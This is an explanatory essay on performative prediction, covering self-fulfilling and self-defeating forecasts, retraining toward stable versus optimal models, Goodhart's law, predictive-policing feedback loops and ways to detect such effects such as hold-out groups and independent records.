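# Performative prediction and how societies can lose track of reality and of their own goals

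## What a performative prediction is

A performative prediction is one that causally affects the outcome it predicts. A forecast of recession can make firms cut their spending, and a navigation app that predicts a clear road can send enough drivers there to congest it. Economists and sociologists have argued about such forecasts for about a century. Computer scientists have had a mathematical theory of them since 2020, because so many decisions about loans, schooling and medical care now start from the output of a statistical model. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces it to the "performative utterance", a sentence whose speaker does something by saying it, such as "I apologise". Scholars of finance also use the word for market models that change the market.

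The usual first example is a bank run described by the sociologist Robert K. Merton in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). It is set in 1932 at the fictional Last National Bank, whose finances are sound. One Wednesday, a rumour that the bank is insolvent brings an unusual number of depositors to the tellers' windows. No bank keeps enough cash on hand to repay everyone at once, so a depositor who sees a queue has good reason to join it, and the longer queue gives the next depositor a stronger reason. By the end of Thursday the bank has failed, although it was solvent when the rumour started and would have stayed open without it.

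A weather forecast, by contrast, doesn't change the weather. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, people pick up umbrellas, but the chance of rain stays the same. Merton's own example was Halley's comet, whose orbit isn't altered by astronomers' predictions. Whether a forecast affects the outcome depends on what it predicts, however. A forecast of how many people will get soaked changes that number, since some of them will hear it and stay dry. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the research, counts weather among the fields where feedback from prediction to outcome is less common, but notes that climate forecasts can inform policies that then affect the environment.

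A weather forecast doesn't affect the rain, so anyone can check the forecaster by taking all the days given a 70% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about 70% of them. This agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies is called calibration. The rumour about the bank gets a perfect score on the same check, which troubled Merton, because whoever spread it can point to the bank's closed doors as proof of having been right all along. He called the result a "reign of error", and his real subject was race. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, claiming that Black workers were strikebreakers. Some of the excluded workers, who had few other jobs open to them, did break strikes, and the unionists took this as confirmation. Merton's evidence against the unionists was that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared in the industries whose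 unions had admitted them.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A self-fulfilling prediction makes itself more likely to come true. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) tests for one by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. If a teacher expects a pupil to do well, teaches her better for that reason, and she does well, the belief passes the test only if low expectations would have made her do badly. If she would have excelled anyway, the teacher judged her correctly. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief only reflected the facts. British drivers' belief that others will keep left meets the first requirement but not the second, because they keep left for that reason and know it. The definition in the first sentence doesn't require this mistake, but the mistake is what makes a self-fulfilling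 prediction so misleading as evidence.

The test is hard to run. Banks do sometimes fail because they were insolvent, and in the record these failures look like those caused by panic. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating the belief at random. For instance, they can tell teachers that some arbitrarily chosen pupils have unusual promise, then compare those pupils with the rest at the end of the year. Economic historians cannot do this with banks, so they ask how many failures the banks' earlier accounts and outside shocks can explain, and treat the rest as possible panics. One of Merton's own examples is the poor funding of Black schools on the ground that Black children were less able. Biggs suspects that this example does not pass his test, because the belief may have been an excuse for hostility, in which case changing the belief alone would have changed nothing.

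A self-defeating prediction makes its own truth less likely. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, repeats the standard example, which the philosopher Roger Buck described in 1963. An agricultural economist publicly predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe him and plant other crops, so there is no glut, and the price may even rise a little. The prediction would have been right if he hadn't made it public.

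People often make predictions in order to change the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that estimate which patients are likely to be back soon after discharge, so that staff can follow up and prevent their return. Some American school districts similarly identify and help pupils who seem unlikely to graduate. If the help works, the people the model rated high-risk do fine, and the model looks inaccurate. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is therefore not enough to tell whether a forecast was useful, because a wrong one may have helped prevent the outcome and a correct one may have done harm.

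Philosophers disagree about what counts as a performative prediction. Harel wants to count only cases in which someone acts because they believe the forecast. A broader definition counts any forecast that causally affects the outcome. Harel points out that this would include a scientist's forecast of how many newspaper reports there will be about science, if it came true simply because newspapers reported it. The broader definition suits statistical models better, because a risk score can affect whether a borrower repays when the lender uses it to set the interest rate, even if the borrower never learns that the score exists.

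### Whether a public forecast can come true

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome, so the forecast would no longer hold. The wheat forecast is an example. On this view, better data would not solve the problem, because it comes from announcing the forecast.

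In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied with a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon independently replied with one about elections in which voters rally to the predicted winner or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster doesn't share and which therefore change nothing, from public predictions, which can alter events. They asked whether a public prediction could do so and still come true.

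Publishing a forecast p leads to an outcome R(p), where R is called the response function and both p and R(p) are on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if p = R(p), in which case p is called a fixed point. The 1954 result is that at least one fixed point exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The proof can be drawn in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of R starts on the left edge, so it starts on or above the diagonal. It ends on the right edge, so it ends on or below the diagonal. Because the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is true.

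Morgenstern was therefore wrong to think that publication must spoil a forecast. However, the theorem does not give a method for finding a fixed point when R is unknown, as it nearly always is, or show how many fixed points there are. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) has since provided an efficient method, which works even when R is discontinuous, because the forecaster may randomise. The paper also shows that a perfectly calibrated forecast can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

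Merton's bank shows why the number of fixed points matters. Suppose a newspaper forecasts the share p of depositors who will withdraw their money, where p = 1 means ruin. Suppose the share who then withdraw is R(p) = 3p² − 2p³. This curve is S-shaped, so hardly anyone withdraws after a low forecast and nearly everyone does after a high one. Setting R(p) = p gives three fixed points, at 0, 1/2 and 1.

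Suppose the newspaper starts at 0.6 and each day publishes the share that withdrew the day before, with depositors responding to each new forecast. The forecast climbs to 0.648, then 0.716, 0.803 and 0.899, and on towards 1. If the newspaper starts at 0.4, the forecast falls to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197 and 0.101, and on towards 0. The fixed point at 1/2 comes true only if the newspaper hits it exactly, because near it the depositors' response increases any error by about half. Only two true forecasts survive small mistakes, "everyone will withdraw" and "nobody will", and both are possible for the same bank with the same accounts. A newspaper that had settled on either could have a perfect record that gave no information about whether the bank was sound.

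### Models that retrain on their own effects

Morgenstern had in mind one authoritative number about a whole economy. A modern lender's model produces a separate number for each applicant, and the lender refits the model as new repayment records come in. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, built a theory for this setting. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed source of data. The paper replaces this with a distribution map, a rule that gives, for each model someone might use, the mix of cases and outcomes that would result from using it. The map covers changes in outcomes, as when a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default, and changes in applicants' features, as when people close credit lines because they have heard that the model counts them. Under this map, the same model always produces the same data, however often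 people have encountered it before. Real borrowers remember past encounters, and later work relaxes this assumption.

The standard remedy when a model's data drift is to retrain it repeatedly, each time on the data that result from using the last version. An example with a single number shows what happens when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a lender publishes a forecast q of the share of its loans that will default, and charges more interest when q is higher, so that the actual share is 0.2 + 0.5q. The lender begins with a forecast of 0.2, which would be correct if forecasts had no effect, but the actual share is 0.3. It retrains to 0.3 and gets 0.35, retrains to 0.35 and gets 0.375, and so on. The forecasts approach 0.4, where retraining no longer changes them because a forecast of 0.4 produces a default share of 0.4.

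A model at such a resting place is performatively stable, meaning that no other model has lower error on the data its use produces. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always reaches a single stable model under two conditions. The error measure must be smooth and curve upwards strongly enough that each refit has a clear best answer, and the data must respond weakly to the model compared with that curvature. With one forecast and squared error, the second condition means that raising the forecast by one point must move the outcome by less than one point. In the lender example, the outcome moves by half a point. At Merton's bank, it moves by about a point and a half when the forecast is near 1/2, which is why the bank has more than one resting place.

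If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. In an example from the same paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is 1/2 or more and 1 whenever it is less. Because the response jumps at 1/2, retraining gives 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that where stable points do exist, an algorithm will also find them if it learns as the data arrive and its average shortfall against the best fixed model in hindsight shrinks to zero. A wide class of learning systems therefore ends up at a stable point, whether or not anyone chose it.

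### Stable against optimal, learning against steering

The lender's stable forecast of 0.4 is exactly right, but a model can also be assessed for performative optimality. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. The lender's error is the expected squared difference between its forecast and a loan's outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. At q = 0.4 this is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because the lender knows the default rate but not which loans will default.

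If the lender publishes 0 instead, the forecast is false, since a fifth of the loans still default. But its expected squared error is 0.20, lower than that of the true forecast. The error is lower because a forecast of 0 leads to a lower interest rate, so fewer borrowers default, and outcomes are easier to predict when defaults are rarer. In this example, a forecast of q has an expected squared error of 0.2 + 0.1q, so the optimal forecast is 0, not the stable, true forecast of 0.4.

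Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to be good at prediction. Learning lowers error by fitting the world as it is, and steering lowers it by making the world easier to predict. On the data that the forecast of 0.4 produced, a forecast of 0 has an error of 0.40, which is 0.16 higher than that of the original forecast, so it is much worse as learning. But forecasting 0 also changes who defaults, and this steering lowers the error by 0.20. Overall, the forecast of 0 has an error 0.04 lower than the forecast of 0.4.

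Here the borrowers gain as well, which may make steering sound like a kindness. That is an accident of the numbers. Let the feedback be stronger, with a default rate of 0.2 + 0.8q:

| Published forecast | Default rate, feedback 0.5 | Squared error | Default rate, feedback 0.8 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.264 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |

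With the stronger feedback, a forecast that everyone will default makes everyone default, so its error is zero. This forecast is both stable and optimal. Retraining alone moves the forecast toward 1, from 0.2 to 0.36, 0.488, 0.59 and so on. Squared error rewards outcomes that are all alike, and the score is the same whether everyone repays or everyone defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the gap between the stable and the optimal model is at most a fixed multiple of how strongly the data respond to the model. If the feedback is weak, a lender that simply retrains will therefore end up near the best it could do. With the feedback of 0.5, the guarantee is weak, because it allows a gap of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual gap is 0.4. These are mathematical results about what feedback of a given strength would do. The paper's trial used real credit records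 but an invented rule for how applicants respond, so it doesn't estimate how strong the feedback is at any actual bank.

At the stable point, everything the lender sees agrees with its forecast, a situation Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. The lender can check that its model is stable by refitting it to the data it has produced and seeing whether anything changes. But checking that the model is optimal would require knowing what data every other model would have produced, and nobody has those data because nobody used those models.

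But a lender that kept its old forecasts could work out how many of its defaults it was causing. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes of the form used here, a part that does not depend on the model plus a feedback coefficient times the forecast. It shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to recover both that part and the coefficient. The lender's first three forecasts were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35. The forecast rose by 0.1 and then by half as much, so the feedback coefficient is 0.5. Subtracting half of the first forecast from the second leaves 0.2, the default rate that would follow a forecast of zero. This works only if the borrowers do not change for other reasons in the meantime. If a recession starts between the first round and the third, the same calculation gives a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong.

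Hardt also considers feedback that is too strong to meet the convergence condition. Suppose a video platform promotes videos with higher predicted watch time, and each extra predicted minute leads people to watch for more than an extra minute. With plain retraining, the predictions then keep growing. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on high predictions makes them converge to values proportional to the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, which here might be the quality of the video. Better videos would still rank above worse ones, even if the predicted minutes were wrong. This assumes that feedback is equally strong for every video. If it is not, the ranking can be wrong too.

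### Goodhart's law and goal displacement

Performative prediction is easy to confuse with Goodhart's law, which Kehrenberg and colleagues word as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In their example, a family learns that a model predicts pupils' success partly from the number of books at home, and buys more books. This raises the prediction without making the child keener on reading, and once enough families do it, the number of books stops being informative. Performative prediction is the broader idea, because an outcome can respond to a prediction without anyone trying to manipulate anything. For example, drivers who crowd on to a road because an app recommended it are only trying to get home.

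Goal displacement happens when a measure or procedure replaces the aim it was meant to serve. Unlike Goodhart's law, which concerns the measure, it concerns the people or institutions that use the measure. For example, the stated goal of the lender with the stronger feedback is presumably to have its loans repaid, and it forecasts defaults to serve that goal. If its managers come to judge the forecasting department by forecast error alone, the department can do best by announcing that every borrower will default, since that forecast would turn out to be correct.

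## The argument, and how it differs from ordinary forecasting error

A lender that causes some of the defaults it forecasts can still find this out, by trying lower interest rates or by asking how similar borrowers fare at other banks. The larger argument is that a whole society can get into the lender's position and have nowhere else to look. It has six premises:

1. Institutions act on predictions.
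2. Their actions change the outcomes, or at least the records of the outcomes.
3. The institutions use those records to judge the predictions, and often to make the next ones.
4. Independent checks disappear. An independent check is evidence about outcomes that neither the prediction nor the actions based on it have influenced.
5. People adjust what they report to fit the prediction.
6. People go on to adjust what they pursue to fit it.

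The argument has two conclusions. The first is that the society loses its shared reality, meaning facts that people can check and know that others also accept. The second is that its institutions stop pursuing their stated goals. Both conclusions depend on the first three premises. The society loses its shared reality only if independent checks also disappear and people report the predicted result, because otherwise someone still knows the facts and can tell everyone else. Institutions stop pursuing their stated goals if people start to pursue the predicted result for its own sake, which can happen even while the facts are easy to see.

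A police department could lose track of reality without losing track of its goals, or the reverse. Suppose it wants to reduce burglary, but learns about burglaries only from its own patrols, which go where its software predicts. It still has its goal but can't tell whether it is meeting it. Now suppose that a yearly survey of residents shows exactly where burglaries happen, but commanders win promotion by making arrests inside the predicted areas. The department knows where the burglaries are but has stopped trying to reduce them. Still, each loss makes the other more likely. Commanders who care only about arrests have little reason to pay for the survey, and without the survey nobody can show that they are neglecting burglary.

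Examples of the first three premises are easy to find. It is much harder to establish that independent checks disappear, and the loss of shared reality depends on this. One good survey, or a comparison with one town that never used the predictions, may be enough to show that the predictions are wrong.

### Why a true prediction can hide a mistake

Forecasters usually learn that a method is bad when its forecasts fail. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that a self-fulfilling prediction removes this warning. They call the result "errors without error signals" and illustrate it with three police captains who receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. A software bug has made the predictions random, but nobody knows this. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted areas. Captain Rotation uses the predictions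 only to share out the hard shifts fairly, and keeps the number of officers in each area the same. Captain Avoidance keeps her officers away from the predicted areas to spare them stress.

The table illustrates the story with invented numbers. Every area has ten offences a month. Residents report one of them, and each patrol finds two more. Areas without a prediction always get one patrol.

| Captain | Patrols in a predicted area | Crimes recorded there | Crimes recorded in any other area |
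|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Rotation | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Avoidance | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Rotation and Avoidance can see that something is wrong and can complain to the data scientists. But Deployment finds two-thirds more crime in the predicted areas than elsewhere, so she trusts the software more. King and Mertens call this growing trust a credibility feedback loop. If the data scientists also feed her records back into the model, the predictions change too, which King and Mertens call an outcome feedback loop.

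The captain's error is to treat the crime figures as independent of her patrols. Organisations can make this error more likely by separating the people who make predictions from those who act on them. King and Mertens quote a *Harvard Business Review* article that advises companies to keep their statisticians apart from the managers who use the results. If asked to explain the rise in recorded crime, the data scientist can then say she only predicted it, and the captain can say she only responded to a prediction. Neither intended the rise or is well placed to notice that they produced it together.

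The extra patrols in this example change only the record of crime, but a prediction can also change the thing it is about. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder work, and the pupil learns more from it. Or the teacher may teach the pupil as before and mark the essays more generously. Either way, the pupil gets the high mark that the teacher expected. King and Mertens count both cases as self-fulfilling. They also count cases in which the pupil would have found some other motivation and succeeded without the teacher's help, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning was about to start one. Biggs's test leaves those cases out, because it asks whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. In all of these cases, the teacher sees the expected mark and gets no warning that the expectation helped produce it.

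An outsider could still have warned Captain Deployment, and King and Mertens concede that she should perhaps have seen the problem herself, since the mechanism is simple. They also say that most predictions that affect their own outcomes become less accurate as a result, as Captain Avoidance's do, and that these errors reveal the problem. Their argument therefore explains why an institution with a self-fulfilling prediction would see no reason to look for an independent check, but it doesn't show that no such check exists.

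In *Prophecy*, a podcast conversation (Véliz and Green, 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz and Green discuss an applicant whom a hiring algorithm rates as unemployable. If most employers use similar software trained on similar data, they all turn him down, and the company that sells the software can count his unemployment as a correct prediction. The example suggests how checks on a prediction could disappear, though a single employer who hired him anyway would supply the missing evidence about whether the rating was right. How far the example applies to real labour markets therefore depends on how alike the employers' systems are, and on how many employers hire through friends and former colleagues. Véliz describes a man who is always rejected when he applies in the ordinary way, though senior people at technology companies keep trying to recruit him.

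### Predictions as orders

The broader subject of Véliz's 2026 book *Prophecy* is power. She argues in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026) that most predictions contain "veiled orders" and that people who believe them uncritically are obeying in advance. A technology executive who announces that everyone will soon use his product is selling it, and if enough people believe him and buy it, his forecast comes true.

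Such a prediction can also deter people from testing it. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz tells the story of an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France who correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. The alarmed king arranged for his servants to throw the astrologer out of a window at his signal, but first he asked the man how long he would live. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and the king never gave the signal. If Louis believed the prediction, he could test it only by risking his own life.

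Véliz goes further and claims that predictions about people become more accurate because someone is controlling them. Her extreme case is a prisoner, whose whereabouts tomorrow are easy to predict. The prisoner is a fair example of steering, but the general claim goes too far. A researcher who keeps her forecasts private can get better at estimating how many people will take the eight o'clock train without controlling any of them.

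Martin Cohen criticizes a different part of the book in The Philosopher's review *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). Véliz holds that no statement about the future is a fact, and Cohen answers that two and two will still make four tomorrow. The argument about institutions hardly depends on who is right, because a forecast can be useful without being a fact. Véliz accepts this in The Maybe's interview *Beware the AI Prophets* (2026), saying that a rain app may give a very good educated guess if its 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time. Cohen's more serious objection is to her advice to lose interest in prophets and worldly power. He says that people trying to stop a war or save a species have to think about likely futures and about power.

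Véliz also advises asking who is making a prediction, on what evidence, and who gains if people believe it. In September 2026 she applied these questions to claims that AI has more than a 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030. These are good questions, but the answers can't settle whether a forecast is right, because someone who profits from it may still be correct. Her idea of a veiled order also works differently for warnings. The order is to prevent the predicted event, so the prediction fails if people obey. Her account covers forecasts that come true because people believe them, but it leaves out this other way a forecast can exert power.

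The sociologist Mona Sloane asks what happens to a society's aims when prediction becomes a routine way of running it, whereas Véliz asks who gives the orders. In *A dangerous proposition*, taken from her 2026 book *Predicted*, Sloane calls this the "prediction paradigm". She objects to using prediction to organise social life, though she accepts that it was an excellent tool for building aeroplanes and telephones, because engineers need to know how materials will behave. AI systems use data from a shared past to predict each person's future, and she argues that relying on them leaves little room to discuss which futures people want. For example, a school district that concentrates only on predicting which pupils will fail may stop discussing what it ought to teach them.

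A society can lose its goals this way without any false records, since every forecast in the school district could be accurate. Testing Sloane's claim would require comparing how institutions set their aims before and after they adopted predictive systems. Sloane doesn't think the change is irreversible. In the University of Virginia interview *Predicted* (2026), she describes AI as a social arrangement that people have the power to reshape.

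### When reports stop describing anything

Neither Véliz nor Sloane explains why people who can see that a prediction is wrong would stop saying so. Two bloggers, Benjamin Hoffman and Jessica Taylor, offer an explanation adapted from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who used "simulacrum" to mean a copy that no longer has an original. In *Simulacra and Subjectivity*, Hoffman (2020) describes four "simulacrum levels", or ways of using a statement. At the first level, someone says there is food over there because there is, and the group can plan accordingly. At the second, he knows where the food is but says there is a lion there, so that he can keep the food for himself. At the third, "there's food over there" has become a call to move in that direction, and anyone who asks whether there really is food seems naive or opposed to the move. At the fourth, people no longer expect such sentences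 to describe anything and choose them strategically, each trying to stay slightly ahead of the others.

A company's sales forecast could change in the same way. At first, a manager forecasts 10% growth because she expects it. Her successor expects 2% but says 10% to get a bigger budget. Later, saying "10%" signals support for the plan, and a colleague who asks for evidence sounds disloyal. In the end, managers pick whichever number they expect the others to back.

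The step from the second level to the third matters most for shared reality. A liar has to know where the food is to keep others away from it, so somebody still knows the facts, and an investigator might get them from him. When everyone repeats a number to show loyalty, there may be nobody left who knows the true number.

Hoffman doesn't regard every statement at the third level as a corrupted description. Much body language, for instance, was never meant to describe anything. He also quotes Zack Davis's comment that some questions have no right answer and people need only agree, as when a group must choose one of several accurate maps. But Davis warns that people who treat every question this way will hear a factual correction as lobbying for the other side. The levels are a classification, so they can't show that any group has moved from one to the next, or how common the change is. Evidence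 for that has to come from cases where someone can compare what people reported with what they knew.

### Misses, more data and false alarms

Ordinary forecasting error is easier to find because the outcome does not respond to the forecast. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, and the true chance on those days is 50%. If her forecasts were right, about 70 of those days would be wet, and chance would usually move that number by only about five either way. A count near 50 is therefore far too low to be bad luck, and 1,000 such days would give even stronger evidence. She can then correct her method, and the rain will not change in response.

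Captain Deployment also collects more data, the usual remedy for uncertainty, but more of the same data makes her more confident in a mistake. After one month, the gap between five crimes and three could be chance. After three years it isn't, and she has strong evidence that more crime appears in the record wherever the software points. Her forecasts can keep scoring well as long as she keeps sending the patrols.

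The contrast isn't perfect. A forecaster of rare disasters may wait decades for a miss, even if nobody acts on her forecasts. Biased data can also mislead people without any feedback. Véliz and Green discuss an Amazon hiring algorithm that marked down CVs suggesting the applicant was a woman, such as those that mentioned a women's football team. It did so because most of the people the company had judged good candidates over the previous ten years were men. That bias came from past judgements, and better data might have reduced it. Feedback would begin if Amazon rejected women on the algorithm's advice and then trained the next version on the people it had hired, because the rejected women could never add a record of good work to the data. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that researchers on algorithmic fairness have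 given a lot of attention to bias and very little to predictions that steer outcomes.

Self-defeating predictions cause the opposite confusion, because a warning that works looks like a false alarm. In March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if the government did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. Britain went into lockdown a week later, and the first wave killed roughly a tenth of that number. Critics cited the gap as proof that the estimate was too high. But the government and the public did respond, so the gap doesn't show whether the estimate was wrong.

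The low death toll doesn't show that the model was right either, because a badly exaggerated estimate could also have frightened the government into a lockdown, and the toll would then have looked much the same. Many people would have stayed at home even without an order, so the scenario in which nobody changed their behaviour was never likely.

Some of the model's assumptions were easier to check, such as its assumption that about 0.9% of infected people would die. After the first wave, Helen Ward and colleagues at Imperial tested a large sample of people in England for antibodies, which show past infection. They estimated that about 6% of adults had caught the virus and that about 0.9% of infected people had died. This was close to an independent check on the model's death rate, because lockdown greatly changed how many people caught the virus but had much less effect on the share of infected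 people who died. The blood tests could not show how many people would have caught the virus without a lockdown.

### A forecast that passes the tests

The standard test of a forecast is calibration, which statisticians can make stricter by applying it separately to many subgroups. Perdomo proves that a forecast that influences its own outcome can pass all of these tests, to within any margin, and still explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest possible error.

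In the simplest case, an event's probability always equals the published forecast. If the forecaster publishes 30%, the event happens 30% of the time, so any forecast she publishes is calibrated. If she always publishes 50%, the outcomes are like coin tosses, and her forecasts, though calibrated, don't help anyone predict them. A forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% or 100%.

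Perdomo's own example is harder because every possible forecast is miscalibrated by one percentage point. The event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5. But the forecaster can toss a coin each day to decide whether to publish 0.5 or a number a tiny bit higher. The event happens 51% of the time on days when she publishes 0.5 and about 49% of the time on the other days, so over all the days her forecasts match the outcomes on average.

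A checker could catch her by separating the two kinds of day, but only with a test that reacts sharply to a tiny difference between forecasts. The theorem covers tests whose result changes smoothly with the forecast, and she can pass any of those by bringing her two numbers close enough together. Her expected squared error is again about 0.25, within 0.0001 of the worst possible in this example, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of 0.01. To anyone who looks only at the data, she seems to be correctly describing a process she doesn't affect.

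This proves that such a case can exist, but not how often real forecasts behave this way. It still rules out calibration as a general safeguard. Lower error would not be a safe guide either, because in Perdomo's example forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same low error but lead to opposite outcomes.

### Where the patrols go

Since 2011, many American cities have used software that predicts when and where crime will be high. Police patrol the predicted places, and the crimes they record there become part of the data for later predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) uses a mathematical model to explain why police may keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

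Suppose two districts, East and West, have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have left a record with 60 crimes in East and 40 in West. Each day, the department sends its one patrol to a district chosen at random in proportion to the record, and adds any crime the patrol finds. On average, East gets 60% of the patrols, so it produces 60% of the new entries and its expected share of the record stays at 60%. In a particular city, luck may move the share to 55% or 65% early on, but it will then settle, because each new entry changes a longer record by less. Nothing in the process pulls the share back towards the true figure of 50%.

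Ensign and Friedler describe the process with an urn in which each recorded crime is a ball in its district's colour. The department draws a ball to decide where to patrol, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. Districts with more balls are patrolled more often, and patrols add balls faster where the crime rate is higher. As a result, a district with just 51% of the crime could eventually attract almost 100% of the patrols.

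The district with more crime can take a very long time to dominate the record. Suppose the true crime rate is 10% higher in West than in East, and the record again starts with 60 entries for East and 40 for West. Based on how fast each district's entries grow, the record needs about 7,000 entries before West draws level and over 100 trillion before West holds 90% of them. If West has twice as much crime as East, about 8,000 entries are enough for it to reach 90%. When the difference is small, the more realistic worry is that the original 60/40 bias persists. The result also depends on the rule for sending patrols. A department that always patrolled the district with the longer record would send every patrol to East from the first day, even if the two districts had the same amount of crime.

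Ensign and Friedler also show how to correct the loop by filtering the data that go into the software. In the two-district example, the department can keep each discovery with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols, so it keeps 40% of the discoveries in East and 60% of those in West. East then adds entries to the record at a rate proportional to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and West at a rate proportional to 0.4 × 0.6, which is the same. The record now moves towards the true 50/50 split. Ensign and Friedler find that including crimes reported by residents weakens the runaway effect but does not remove it without a correction of this kind.

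In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the loop with real data from Oakland, California. They applied the published algorithm behind PredPol, then the best-known of these products, to police records of drug crime. For comparison, they used a national survey, which doesn't depend on where police patrol, to estimate where people used drugs. Estimated drug use was common across the city, but the police records were concentrated in poorer and mostly non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have directed police at Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent them, and under that assumption its forecasts for those places kept rising. PredPol said that it did not use its software to predict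 drug crime.

A field test in Los Angeles was more reassuring. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used data from an experiment in which officers received maps from either the algorithm or the department's human analysts, chosen at random each day. The shares of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. More arrests took place in the areas the algorithm picked, but no more than expected given the higher recorded crime there. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol, so they had an interest in the result, though random assignment is a strong design.

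In the experiment, the algorithm added no detectable racial disparity to what the analysts were already doing, but that doesn't establish whether the analysts' patrols were fair to begin with. The experiment is also a weak test for a feedback loop, because the algorithm and the analysts used the same crime records. If the algorithm's patrols had distorted those records, the analysts would have based their next maps on the distorted data too. However, the experiment concerned burglary and car crime, which victims often report themselves, so the police data depended less on patrols than data on drug crime does. The results of the Oakland simulation and the Los Angeles experiment can therefore both be correct for the crimes they covered.

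Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the company, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. Police elsewhere still use similar systems. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) counted 32 British police forces that had used software to predict where crime would happen. In August 2025 the British government announced a new crime-prediction map for England and Wales, with prototypes due by April 2026 and a finished system by 2030. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, like those in the urn model.

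### Telling the two kinds of error apart

An institution can test whether a forecast is causing its own success by changing how it uses the forecast, but not by collecting a longer track record. The most direct method is a hold-out group, a set of cases in which the institution makes the prediction but deliberately doesn't act on it. Suppose a lender forecasts that 40% of a group of borrowers will default, and therefore charges them a higher rate. It picks some of them at random and gives them the low rate it would charge if it expected no defaults. If 40% of the borrowers paying the higher rate default but only 20% of the hold-out group do, the forecast was right only because the lender acted on it.

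Hold-outs also separate good warnings from false alarms. Say a school identifies 100 pupils who may drop out, gives them extra help, and sees 90 graduate. The warnings may have been wrong, or the help may have worked. If only 70% of similar pupils graduate when the school identifies them but gives them no extra help, the help has kept about 20 pupils in school.

An institution can learn more by randomising how it uses the forecast than by only switching it off. The lender could treat randomly chosen borrowers as though their forecasts were 10%, 20% or 30%. If 25%, 30% and 35% of them default, each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a percentage point to the default rate. Experimenters can also invent the prediction. In an experiment published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to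 make remarkable intellectual gains. As King and Mertens recount, the experimenters had picked these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils' IQ scores had risen more than those of the others. Psychologists have disputed the size of this effect ever since, but because the pupils were chosen at random, differences in ability between the two groups are unlikely to explain it.

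An easier check is to have someone else record the outcome. A survey of crime victims doesn't record more crimes just because police patrolled an area more often, and an outside examiner who hasn't heard a teacher's predictions won't mark pupils more generously because she expected them to do well. This method catches predictions that change how outcomes are recorded but can miss those that change the outcomes themselves. If the teacher's high expectations led her to teach some pupils better, the examiner will correctly find that they know more, and her prediction will look like good judgement.

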